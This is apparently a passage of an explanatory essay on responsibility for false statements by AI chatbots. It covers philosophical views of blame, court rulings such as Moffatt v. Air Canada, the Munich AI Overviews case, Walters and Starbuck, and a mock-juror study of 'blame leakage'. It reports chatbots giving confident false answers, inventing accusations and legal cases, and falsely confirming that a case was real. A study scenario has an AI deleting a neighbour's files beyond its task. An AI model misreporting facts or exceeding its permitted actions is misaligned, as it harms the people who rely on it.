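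Löhr thinks the proxy view fails for more sophisticated chatbots. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that learns its owner's habits over a year. He argues that if it wrongly says the sun is shining, the owner has no complaint against Amazon, which sold a working product that is still learning. No human made the statement, so either the chatbot is responsible for it or the chatbot has said nothing. Löhr prefers to broaden the notion of responsibility to include the chatbot.

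But he accepts the proxy view for purchases. If someone orders chocolate through Alexa, Amazon owes them the chocolate, and if socks arrive instead, Amazon owes them an apology. The insurer's assistant is much closer to this case than to the remark about the weather, because its answer concerns what the insurer will pay, and the insurer never told the customer that the assistant needed a year to learn the company's policies.

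The proxy view is harder to apply to general chatbots. *Chatting with Bots* objects that there is often no clear principal, meaning a person or company on whose behalf the chatbot speaks. If the customer had put the same question to a general chatbot on her phone, the insurer would have had no part in the reply, and the chatbot's developer would hardly have vouched for the terms of another company's policy. The developer could still be to blame for building a model that sounded certain about a document it had not read. But her complaint would then be about a carelessly made product, and she might not be able to say that anyone had broken their word to her.

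### Whether the model itself can deserve blame

The case for blaming the model is stronger than it was when Matthias wrote. The assistant had found the exclusion, and nothing outside it forced its exact wording. It can respond to criticism, give reasons and correct itself, which is much of what people want when they call someone to account. Löhr adds that users have no other words for what happens in these conversations. A user who says "that was wrong" and gets an apology seems to be holding the chatbot responsible, and this is useful because it can lead to a better answer.

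Some of Danaher's reasons for doubt have held up better than others. He argued that AI systems work best when they do not copy human thinking, and gave chess computers and face recognition as examples. A model that writes out its reasoning in English looks more like a human thinker than those systems did, though the writing may not show how it reached its answer. More fluent answers do not resolve his other doubts, which concern whether a program can have real beliefs and intentions and whether it can be sensitive to moral reasons.

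Sanctions pose a separate problem. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argues that we cannot hold a machine responsible because we cannot punish it. The developer could retrain or withdraw the model, but these are repairs, and nobody has shown that they are bad for the model. The customer's criticism may also stay within her own conversation. Unless someone at the insurer or the developer acts on it, the next customer could get the same false answer.

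The three senses of responsibility seem to lead to different verdicts on the model. It is answerable in a thin sense, since a user can ask it for reasons and sometimes get useful ones. The false answer might be attributable to it if the same disregard for accuracy appeared across many conversations, though that would show a settled tendency, not necessarily a value. The model is not accountable as long as nothing counts as a sanction for it. A better theory of machine interests could change that last verdict, but the customer has suffered a loss either way.

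Blaming the model could also protect the companies. Danaher warns that manufacturers might make robots more humanlike, and less open about what they are doing, to draw blame away from themselves. Joo's results are mixed, so it is unclear how well this would work.

This argument is about the effects of blaming the model, not about what the model deserves. The insurer would be just as careless even if the model were also to blame. But people sometimes treat blame as if it were limited, so that blaming the model leaves less for the company, and the company's lawyers will encourage them to. That is a good reason to be slow to blame a model in public, or at least to also ask who chose to use it.

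### How much common opinion counts

These arguments support some common judgements better than others. The public's tendency to blame the deployer first fits both the negligence argument and the idea that an insurer vouches for what its website tells customers. People also have good reason to blame a developer more once they learn what it knew. But they seem mistaken when they blame an AI more because it is described as having a dog and liking hiking, since neither detail makes it better able to understand a policy. Much of the extra blame on people who work beside an AI looks like a moral crumple zone. The common view that users should check answers is reasonable advice, but a weak reason to blame someone who trusted an insurer about its own policy.

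Whether widespread agreement can make the public right about blame depends on what responsibility is. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that holding people responsible is largely a matter of feeling resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes towards them. *Responsibility gaps and technology* calls the significance of these attitudes a central, unresolved question in the debate about AI. If responsibility depends on them, common reactions help to determine what it is, but if it depends only on an agent's capacities, most people could be wrong about who has it. Even on Strawson's view, resentment can be misplaced. Someone who resents a stranger for stepping on his foot should stop when he learns that somebody pushed her.

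The wish to punish deserves particular suspicion. If anger at wrongdoers evolved because punishing them prevented further harm, people would feel it whether or not anyone deserved to suffer, so its strength tells us little about desert. Danaher describes a practical reason to respect the wish anyway. Some legal theorists think people have fairly fixed intuitions about justice and lose trust in courts that ignore them, while critics think these intuitions vary between cultures and can change. Either way, the risk of losing trust is a reason for courts to consider public opinion, but it does not make that opinion correct.

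Public opinion matters more to what a company has vouched for than to whether a model has a mind. Assertion is a social practice, and what counts as a company's word depends partly on what its customers can reasonably expect. If most customers take an answer on an insurer's website as the insurer's own, and the insurer knows this and benefits from it, their shared understanding helps to make it so. A model, by contrast, would not acquire a mind because most people thought it had one. Customers might one day treat such assistants as unreliable and check their answers against the policy. But an insurer that still invited customers to ask about their cover would have little reason to complain when one of them believed the reply.

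## Whom courts hold responsible for false statements by AI systems

A court can decide whether the insurer owes its customer $2,000 without settling who deserves the blame. It asks whose statement the false answer was, what duty that party owed her, what kind of fault the law requires, and whether she could reasonably rely on the answer.

How these questions apply depends on the legal claim. The customer would probably claim negligent misrepresentation, meaning that she lost money by relying on something another party had carelessly told her. Many other lawsuits about AI allege defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In those cases, the victim is the person the statement is about, who may never have used the AI system. The court therefore asks how a reader would have understood the statement.

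### An airline and its chatbot

The closest real case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

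Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission", because in effect it made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. That description was Rivers's reading of an argument that the airline never explained, though the security expert Bruce Schneier presents it as the airline's own phrase in *AI and Liability* (2026). Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

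Air Canada owed Moffatt reasonable care because it was selling Moffatt a service. Rivers found that it had not taken that care, but he had little evidence because the airline disclosed nothing about its chatbot. An airline with good test results for its chatbot might have defended itself better.

Rivers also found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. But it could not explain why a customer should trust one part of the site more than another, or check one part against another. Rivers awarded C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was the difference in fares and the rest was interest and fees. (He made two slips in adding up the fares, which cost Moffatt C$20.)

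The insurer's customer could use much of this reasoning, though a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. She could also show that the false answer caused her loss, because she turned down a free change of dates after reading it. The insurer could supply a copy of its contract terms, which Air Canada relied on its own terms without doing. If the policy said that nothing on the website could change its terms, a court would have to decide whether that also excused a careless statement about them, a question Rivers did not address.

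### Google's AI Overviews in German courts

In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for a scam, which Google's search box had suggested. Above the usual links, Google displayed an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from web pages. The summary began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, linked it to unrelated companies, and advised readers on how to respond. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

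The publisher complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the complaint at that email address and referred the publisher to an online form, which the publisher used. Three weeks later, Google asked for more information. On 28 May the Munich Regional Court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

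German law is more lenient towards search engines that help people find others' statements than towards companies that make their own. The judges treated the AI overview as Google's own statement because it answered the question with new wording and a new structure, gave advice, and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. They held Google responsible for the results because it had chosen to offer the AI and only it could influence the algorithms.

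Both sides cited earlier rulings by Germany's highest civil court, which had required search engines to act only after someone alerted them to an obvious violation. LG München I gave two reasons for not extending this protection to AI Overviews. A search engine cannot easily check whether claims on other people's web pages are true, but Google can compare its own summary with the pages it draws on. People also need search results to navigate the internet, but not summaries.

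The judges were also concerned that nobody would be liable for some false claims. The publisher could not sue the linked websites for claims they had never made, and if Google had to act only on obvious violations, it would not be liable for a claim that took some investigation to disprove. Philosophers describe similar responsibility gaps, but the court could close this one by deciding whose statement the claim was.

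The publisher did not have to prove fault, because the case was about stopping the false claims, and German law allows a victim to stop an unlawful interference whether or not anyone was careless. Compensation, which was not at issue, generally does require fault. The judges considered but did not need to decide whether Google's duty to check begins only once someone complains, since the publisher had complained and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources.

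Four days later, a Berlin court took a more lenient view of AI Overviews. A perfume company complained that they mentioned its brands while directing people to cheaper imitations. The court rejected the claim because users would see the overviews as a way of searching, not as Google's own advertising. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker says the two courts have markedly different views of what a search engine does, and finds Berlin's more realistic. Another law firm, SKW Schwarz, thinks the rulings can be reconciled (*When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged*, 2026). That seems right, because the Berlin court had to decide whether Google was using trademarks to promote its own goods, and the overviews in that case stayed close to their sources.

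Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google will appeal the Munich ruling, so the ruling may not last. A news search found no decision on the appeal. The outcome matters because Google may produce a large number of wrong summaries. Schneier estimates 16,000 every second, based on an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number must be lower, and he accepts that most errors are harmless.

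The insurer's assistant also answers in its own words, and its answer contradicted its source. But Google both develops and deploys AI Overviews, while the insurer only offers its assistant to customers and another company controls the underlying algorithms. A court could therefore apply parts of the Munich court's reasoning to either company. It would more likely apply them to the insurer, because the insurer offered the assistant as a source of answers about its own policies.

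### Proof of fault in the American cases

Two American cases show how much can depend on fault. In the first, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) recounts that the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit about firearms. After several failed attempts, it invented an accusation against Walters, who had no part in the lawsuit.

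A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. According to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), the judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, and Riehl had not believed it. That would have been enough to defeat the claim, but the judge also found no proof that OpenAI was at fault.

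Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make things up. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the judge's reply that this standard would amount to strict liability. Knowing that a publisher can make mistakes does not make it negligent to publish. Walters also presented no evidence of what precautions a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have taken. As a public figure, he faced an even harder test, actual malice, and could not prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

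A better-prepared claimant might do better on negligence. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) reports that, before the ruling, a legal clinic at New York University urged the judge to ask whether OpenAI could have used a different design that would have prevented the harm. The insurer's customer could make that kind of argument by pointing to a specific, inexpensive check that the insurer left out, such as comparing each reasoning trace with its answer. Her complaint would then go beyond the claim that the insurer knew its assistant could be wrong.

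In the second case, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over 22 statements that its AI products allegedly made about him between August and October 2025. They included false accusations of sexual assault, claims about an ex-wife who does not exist, and a story that he had shot a man in the leg. Google did not argue that any of them were true. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Her ruling means only that Starbuck could conceivably win if his allegations are true. Google had relied heavily on the Walters ruling, but the two cases differ in several ways.

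| | Walters | Starbuck |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of the ruling | After both sides had gathered evidence | Before they had done so |
| Readers | One journalist | Allegedly his children, colleagues and many strangers |
| Readers' belief | The journalist did not believe the output, which counted against Walters | Delaware law does not require proof that readers believed it |
| Warning to the company | No evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known | Allegedly posts to Google staff from 2023 and two notices to its lawyers in 2025 |
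| Alleged fault | Releasing a system known to make errors | Designing a system to defame him and ignoring his complaints |

Starbuck's complaints to Google may matter most, because a company can investigate a reported false statement even if it could not have foreseen it. Google argued that the notices might not have reached the people responsible for its AI, and Adams left that question open. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that particular people at Google acted with actual malice, because the law does not attribute actual malice to a company as a whole. The insurer would also find it harder to argue that it could not have known its assistant was overlooking exclusions if other customers had already reported the problem.

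A news search found no later ruling in Starbuck's case and no appeal in Walters's. Starbuck also sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot but later dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Other claims against Google were still unresolved when lawyers and commentators last described them. One is by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom an AI summary falsely identified as a sex offender. Another is by the company Wolf River Electric, which was trying to return its case to state court, according to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*.

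### Whether a warning is a defence

In its defence against Walters, OpenAI pointed to its warnings that ChatGPT could be unreliable and argued that "probabilistic" outputs can never really be statements of fact. It also noted that its terms make users responsible for what they generate, and described ChatGPT as a private drafting tool, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits that a story may be untrue and then tells it anyway. He argued that a few disclaimers should not be enough to avoid liability, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025).

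The judge gave weight to both the warnings and the other evidence (Mealey's, *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him*, 2025). Riehl had watched ChatGPT fail several times before it produced the accusation, so he had more reason to doubt it than most people who read a single fluent answer would. The ruling is therefore weak support for the idea that a standard warning protects a company whenever someone believes a false answer.

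Google also argued that its warnings defeated Starbuck's claim. The Delaware Superior Court declined to consider this argument yet because it did not know what the warnings said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck had seen them. It also noted that Google had cited no case on how a warning would affect a claim of deliberate falsehood. Warning that a statement might be wrong would presumably not excuse a company that spread it knowing it was false.

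Google argued before LG München I that users could check an overview against its links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a speaker is normally liable for a false statement even if people could disprove it with more research. German courts apply the same rule to a newspaper's front page, because many people read only the headline. The overview made sense by itself, and nothing in it indicated that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

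That last point also applies to the insurer, which put the assistant on its website so that customers could get answers without phoning or reading the whole policy. A general warning would be some evidence that the customer should have been careful, but a court could reasonably ask what she was supposed to do with an answer she could not rely on.

### What a chatbot's account of itself can prove

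Starbuck's case relies partly on answers Google's chatbot gave him about itself. According to his complaint, these answers included admissions that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe these answers while claiming that the chatbot constantly makes things up.

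Adams let him use both admissions for now. She thought it possible that the chatbot tracks its users, can examine its own design and had reported both accurately. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) highlights the theory as "sensational", a word the judge also used.

"Possible" is a very low standard, and at trial Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. The chatbot's exact user count is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a precise figure without access to any records. Its account of its own design is little better, because Hao and colleagues found that models that have to explain an answer often give an unrelated reason. A chatbot may also agree with the person questioning it, and Google suggests that manipulative prompts produced the admission of bias.

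Google's own records would be much better evidence. Usage logs could show how many people received the statements, and design documents and staff messages could show whether anyone intended to harm Starbuck. The admissions have been useful mainly in helping him reach the stage where he can ask for those records.

The reasoning trace in the insurer's case is more reliable evidence, because the model wrote it before the answer and not in response to an accusation. It proves that the model had access to the exclusion and that checking the trace could have caught the error. It does not prove that anyone at the insurer knew about the error, and it may not show why the model made it. If the customer later asked the assistant why it had misled her, and it replied that the insurer had told it to, she should ask for the insurer's instructions, which would confirm or refute that claim.

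### When the user has a duty to check

Courts are much less forgiving when the user is a lawyer. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes.

The judge did not object to using AI for legal research, but lawyers who sign a brief present its contents to the court as their own and must make reasonable inquiries first. He found that these lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because they stood by the invented decisions after others questioned whether they existed. They might have avoided the fine if they had corrected the error honestly.

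The lawyers differed from Moffatt in duty and expertise. A lawyer knows how to look up a decision, and the judge and the opposing side depend on it being real. A passenger has no duty to check what an airline says about its own fares. The insurer's customer is like the passenger, while an insurance broker who passed on the assistant's answer to a client would be closer to the lawyers. A user's duty to check need not excuse the company behind the chatbot, since the court that fined the lawyers decided only what they owed the court.

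### Immunity and free speech in the United States

In the United States, some claimants face a further obstacle in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Schneier contrasts a phone company, which is not liable for what callers say, with a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints. Section 230 lets internet companies avoid a newspaper's liability for their users' posts, even when they choose which posts people see.

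The law is unsettled on whether a chatbot's answer counts as information from someone else. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, argues that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. The argument is strong when a model invents an accusation, because nobody else provided it, but harder to judge when a chatbot accurately repeats a false claim from a website.

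A deployer might instead argue that the words came from the developer's model. But Section 230 treats anyone responsible for creating information, even in part, as a provider of it. An insurer that supplied the policy documents and the instructions would struggle to deny that it helped create the answer. The Delaware ruling does not settle any of this, because Google did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case. For the purposes of that motion, Google also assumed that an AI output can be defamatory.

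Courts based the actual malice test on the First Amendment to give people who discuss public figures some room for honest mistakes. It is less clear whether a company deserves the same protection for a sentence that no person wrote or believed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, at least at that early stage. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving the question unresolved.

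LG München I faced a similar question under German law, which also protects opinions. It treated some of the overview's claims as opinions but gave Google's freedom of expression less weight, because an algorithm produced the claims and they did not reflect anyone's convictions. It saw the overview mainly as part of Google's business. American companies that want free-speech protection may have to argue that a chatbot's words are their own, which would make it harder to claim immunity by saying the words are someone else's.

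State governments can also sue, as Florida had done against OpenAI by September 2026. A state could challenge a company's own claims about its product, for example by alleging that a developer falsely advertised its chatbot as safe for medical questions. A court could then judge the advertising without resolving the dispute over whose words a chatbot produces.

### Where courts and the public differ

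Courts and the public hold deployers responsible for similar reasons, starting from the company's obligation to its customers. Rivers saw no difference between a chatbot and an ordinary web page, and YouGov's respondents held companies responsible for errors in both at fairly similar rates. Many people also blame the model, but none of these courts treated it as a party that could be at fault.

Courts and study participants differ more over proof. When Carro and Lagnado told participants that a developer had tested its system badly, participants could blame the developer at once. Walters had to prove what OpenAI had done wrong and what a more careful company would have done. His failure to prove this does not mean that OpenAI was careful. In the Munich case, the publisher did not have to prove fault, so Google may have lost without being careless.

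Courts also give less weight to the idea that users should check AI outputs. Most people in F-Secure's survey accepted that duty, but Rivers and the Munich judges rejected companies' defence that someone could have checked the false statement.

The insurer's customer would not have to prove actual malice, but she would need evidence of carelessness, and most of it would be in the insurer's files. Rivers faced a similar problem when Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. He assumed that any evidence the airline was withholding would not have helped it, and accepted Moffatt's figure. If a court treated missing test records the same way, an insurer that produced no records of its testing could also be found careless. That result would be close to what many people assume from the start, that a company whose chatbot misleads a customer has probably been careless.

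## How a loss is divided once the model is left out

A juror who thinks the insurer's assistant was at fault cannot assign it any fault in the verdict, because the law does not treat a model as a person who can owe damages. The juror has to divide the fault among the customer, the insurer and the developer. Assigning any of the model's share to the customer reduces her compensation.

### Rules for victims and defendants

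American jurors often express fault in percentages, which state law uses to set damages. States differ on how much a victim who was also careless can recover. Under comparative negligence, the court deducts the victim's share of the fault, so a customer who is 10% at fault for a $2,000 loss can recover $1,800. Under contributory negligence, a victim who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Under a common compromise, the court deducts the victim's share if it is below a threshold, usually 50% or 51%, and otherwise awards nothing.

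States also differ on what each defendant owes. Suppose the customer is 10% at fault, the insurer 60% and the developer 30%, and the developer has gone bankrupt. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the customer gets $1,200 from the insurer and cannot recover the other $600. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $1,800 from the insurer, which then has to seek the developer's share itself. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with a large share of the fault, such as 51% or more.

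Nguyen and colleagues call such thresholds "liability cliffs", because a single percentage point can decide whether someone gets paid. With a 50% bar, a customer who is 49% at fault recovers $1,020, and a customer who is 50% at fault recovers nothing.

### What could happen to the model's share

Courts already have ways to deal with a party that was at fault but cannot pay. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a 1983 California case, the parties that could pay were 10% and 40% at fault. The court scaled their shares up in proportion, to 20% and 80%, as if the party that could not pay had never been involved. It refused to split the missing share equally. According to Nguyen and colleagues, proportional scaling is much more common in modern American law than an equal split. A court could treat the model's share in the same way.

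The result would be different if courts treated a chatbot like an employee, because the deployer would take on the chatbot's share of the fault. An employer is generally liable for its employees' carelessness at work, and it takes on the employee's whole share of the fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. Without such a rule for chatbots, a company could reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with a chatbot that makes the same mistakes.

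The comparison with an employee is difficult too, because an employer is liable for wrongs its employee commits, and the law does not regard a model as able to commit one. It is also unclear which company would be the employer, since the developer trained the model and the insurer gave it instructions. A court might reach much the same result more easily by treating the assistant's answer as the insurer's own statement, as Rivers did with Air Canada's chatbot.

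### Dividing the customer's $2,000

Suppose a juror privately thinks that the customer is 10% at fault, the insurer 35%, the developer 25% and the model 30%. The table shows three ways to reassign the model's 30 points and what the customer could recover in a state with comparative negligence. The last two columns assume that the developer cannot pay.

| Who takes the model's 30 points | Customer / insurer / developer | Customer can recover | From the insurer alone, several liability | From the insurer alone, joint liability from 51% |
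|---|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer takes all of them | 10 / 65 / 25 | $1,800 | $1,300 | $1,800 |
| Everyone, in proportion | 14.3 / 50 / 35.7 | $1,714 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| The customer takes 20, each company 5 | 30 / 40 / 30 | $1,400 | $800 | $800 |

Under contributory negligence, the customer would recover nothing in any row, because the juror thought she was partly at fault from the start.

The choice between the top two rows is worth $86 to her if the developer is solvent, but $800 if the developer is bankrupt and the threshold is 51%, because rescaling then leaves the insurer one percentage point short.

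These figures are only an illustration and assume that she sues for negligence. If she claimed instead that the insurer had broken a promise to cover her, a court might not divide the loss at all. Even in a negligence case, a court may find that a customer who relied on a company's answer was not at fault. Rivers awarded Moffatt the difference in fares without assigning Moffatt any fault.

### An experiment with 199 mock jurors

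No real verdict form lists the model, so nobody can tell from verdicts how much fault jurors would have given it or who received that fault instead. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an experiment designed to find out, with 199 Americans who had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers had registered their predictions and methods in advance.

Participants first learned that an action counts as legally relevant fault if it showed a lack of reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four invented cases. The victim lost $100,000 in each case.

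| Case | What happened | Judgements that gave the AI system some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with an AI tool and other software, and a scammer used one of the recordings to trick her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed a friend's advice to fast while on an AI system's diet plan, and ended up in hospital | 9.5% |
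| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for other users | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his website, and it deleted his neighbour's business files from their shared server | 37.1% |

The experiment had three phases. In the first, participants answered questions about cause, intention, obligation and capacity, then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In the second, they learned that the AI system was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while an on-screen calculator showed what the victim would receive.

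Some of the 36% of participants who blamed the AI system did so in only one of their two cases, so it received some fault in only about a quarter of all judgements. Participants disagreed about how separate the system was from its deployer. One gave the AI system 65% of the fault for the deleted files and the deployer none, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the system 35% but thought it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

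People who saw more of a mind in AI were hardly more likely to blame it. Fault correlated at 0.12 with perceived ability to plan and at 0.11 with perceived ability to feel, and neither correlation differed reliably from zero. This is compatible with Joo's finding that a humanlike description increases blame, because Nguyen and colleagues asked how much of a mind participants saw in the AI systems they used in their own lives, not in the one in the story.

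The AI system did not give bad advice in the weight-loss case. The victim's doctor testified that the diet was safe, and the system had warned anyone with a kidney condition to see a doctor first. The harm came from the friend's suggestion to fast, so the low figure for the plan is not evidence that people forgive an AI system for bad advice.

The case offers a hint about how warnings may affect blame. With the AI system left out, participants gave the victim an average of 64.3% of the fault, enough to lose all compensation in a state with a 50% bar. He had ignored a specific warning about his own condition, not a general notice that AI can make mistakes.

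### How well the path model did

When Nguyen and colleagues compared parties two at a time, the path model predicted which party would get more fault much better than it predicted how much each would get. They also tested the model by using it to rank the victim, deployer and user together, based on each participant's own answers. It put parties that had not caused the harm last and those that had caused it on purpose first. Parties that had caused it by accident ranked higher if they had an obligation to prevent it or the capacity to do so, and higher still if they had both.

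The strictest version of the test required a higher-ranked party to get at least as much fault as a lower-ranked one, parties of equal rank to get similar shares, and a party that had not caused the harm to get little or none. Only about 45% of judgements met all these conditions. Without the equal-rank condition, the figure rose to 79% in the first phase and 78% in the second. Some increase was likely anyway, because dropping a condition can never lower the figure.

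This test provides little evidence about how people decide whether someone had an obligation. For each question, a one-line description more or less gave participants the answer, such as that the editor "knew he should ask for consent". They also answered these questions just before dividing the fault, which may have encouraged them to make their answers consistent with that division.

### Blame leakage

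Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" to mean that blame first placed on the AI system moves to the victim or the user, not the deployer. The idea resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, though with blame leakage the person blamed may also be the one who was harmed.

To measure it, they needed a standard for where the AI system's share should go. The absolute standard is that the deployer takes all of it, so any increase for the victim or the user is leakage:

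absolute leakage = increase in the victim's share + increase in the user's share = AI system's original share − increase in the deployer's share

The proportional standard allows everyone's share to grow at the same rate, as in the *Paradise Valley* case. Each party's expected share is then:

expected share = 100 × original share ÷ (100 − AI system's original share)

Proportional leakage is the amount by which the victim and user's combined share of the loss exceeds their combined expected share. It equals the amount by which the deployer's share falls below its expected share.

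Three participants each initially assigned 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. They then reassigned the AI system's 15% very differently.

| Participant | Victim / deployer / user, without the AI system | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 / 55 / 35 | 0 | 0 |
| P099 | 12 / 47 / 41 | 8 | 0 |
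| P033 | 25 / 30 / 45 | 25 | about 17 |

With the model left out, P167 gave the model's whole share to the deployer, and P099 scaled up the shares of all the remaining parties. P033 cut the deployer's share by 10 points, although there was more fault to divide among those parties.

Of the 97 judgements that had given the AI system some fault, 71 (73%) showed absolute leakage. The extra blame went only to the user in 31 of these, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. Proportional leakage appeared in 26 of 95 judgements (27%), excluding the two that had given the AI system all the fault. It went only to the user in 13 of these, only to the victim in 10, and to both in 3. The researchers ignored changes of no more than one point or a tenth of the AI system's original share, whichever was larger.

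The 73% includes people like P099, who may have thought no worse of the victim than before and only needed the numbers to add up to 100. It shows how often people depart from the view that the deployer should absorb everything, which Nguyen and colleagues do not commit to. The 27% is better evidence that people actively shift blame towards the victim or the user.

Even the lower figure may include changes unrelated to the AI system. Some participants may have had second thoughts, and no group repeated the task with the system still on the list to check for this. Also, 25 of the 97 judgements came from the kidnapping and weight-loss cases, whose descriptions said or implied that the deployer had not contributed to the harm. Participants who took those descriptions seriously had good reason not to give the deployer the AI system's share.

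In the insurer's case, the customer is both the victim and the user, so she could receive all the blame that leaks to either of them in the experiment. The case also involves two companies, the insurer and the developer. Every deployer in the experiment had developed its own system, so the results cannot show how jurors would divide the model's share between the two. If the two companies count together as the deployer, the bottom row of the earlier table gives 20 points of absolute leakage and about 16 of proportional leakage.

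### Whether jurors adjust their findings to the rules

Jurors might assign a victim less fault if they know that one more point would bar the victim from recovering anything. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study by Best and Donohue that found a pattern consistent with this in real verdicts. In states that bar victims from recovering at 51% fault, juries were less likely to put more than half the fault on the victim than in states without a bar. The states may differ in other ways, though, so the bar may not be the reason.

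The third phase of the experiment tested this directly. A third of the participants learned only about comparative negligence and several liability, which have no cliffs. Each of the others learned one rule with a cliff: contributory negligence, a 50% bar on victims, joint and several liability for any defendant at fault, or the same liability only for defendants at least 51% at fault. The researchers then compared how often the two groups ended on the side of the threshold that favoured the victim.

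| Rule with a cliff | Increase in findings that favoured the victim | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability at any fault | 0.6 points | −6.4 to 7.5 |
| Contributory negligence | 2.2 points | −2.3 to 6.6 |
| 50% bar on the victim | 4.7 points | −3.0 to 12.5 |
| Joint and several liability from 51% | 6.8 points | −1.3 to 14.9 |

None of these increases was statistically significant on its own, but their total of 3.9 points was (p = 0.036). Participants rarely crossed a threshold between the second and third phases, doing so in 10 of 258 judgements with a cliff and 3 of 131 without one.

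Participants who did cross the threshold rarely admitted that money influenced them. One raised the deployer's fault for the leaked manuscript from 10% to 51%, the lowest figure that would make it liable for the rest. This participant explained that the company might have assured the editor that his data would be safe, though the story included no such assurance. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same explanation as before. The exact numbers make it hard to believe that these were sincere changes of mind.

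The results do not show that jurors ignore cliffs. The data are compatible with an effect of almost 15 points for the 51% rule. The test of contributory negligence was also weak. It needed participants who put the victim's fault between 1% and 20%, and only 14 of the 58 judgements under that rule began in this range. Real jurors also hear lawyers argue over the evidence and then deliberate with one another.

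### The case for joint liability

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability whenever two or more parties cause an indivisible harm by deploying or using generative AI without reasonable care. The victim could then collect the whole award from the deployer, even if blame shifts from the AI system to a user with little money. They cite the precedents of Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability but keep joint and several liability for some kinds of pollution.

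The experiment supports only parts of this policy argument. It suggests that blame does sometimes move to users, and that jurors would not often invent fault to make a company pay. It cannot settle whether a company that was 5% at fault should have to pay for a user who was 90% at fault. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their rule could burden smaller companies and slow innovation, but they expect stronger incentives for safety to outweigh these drawbacks.

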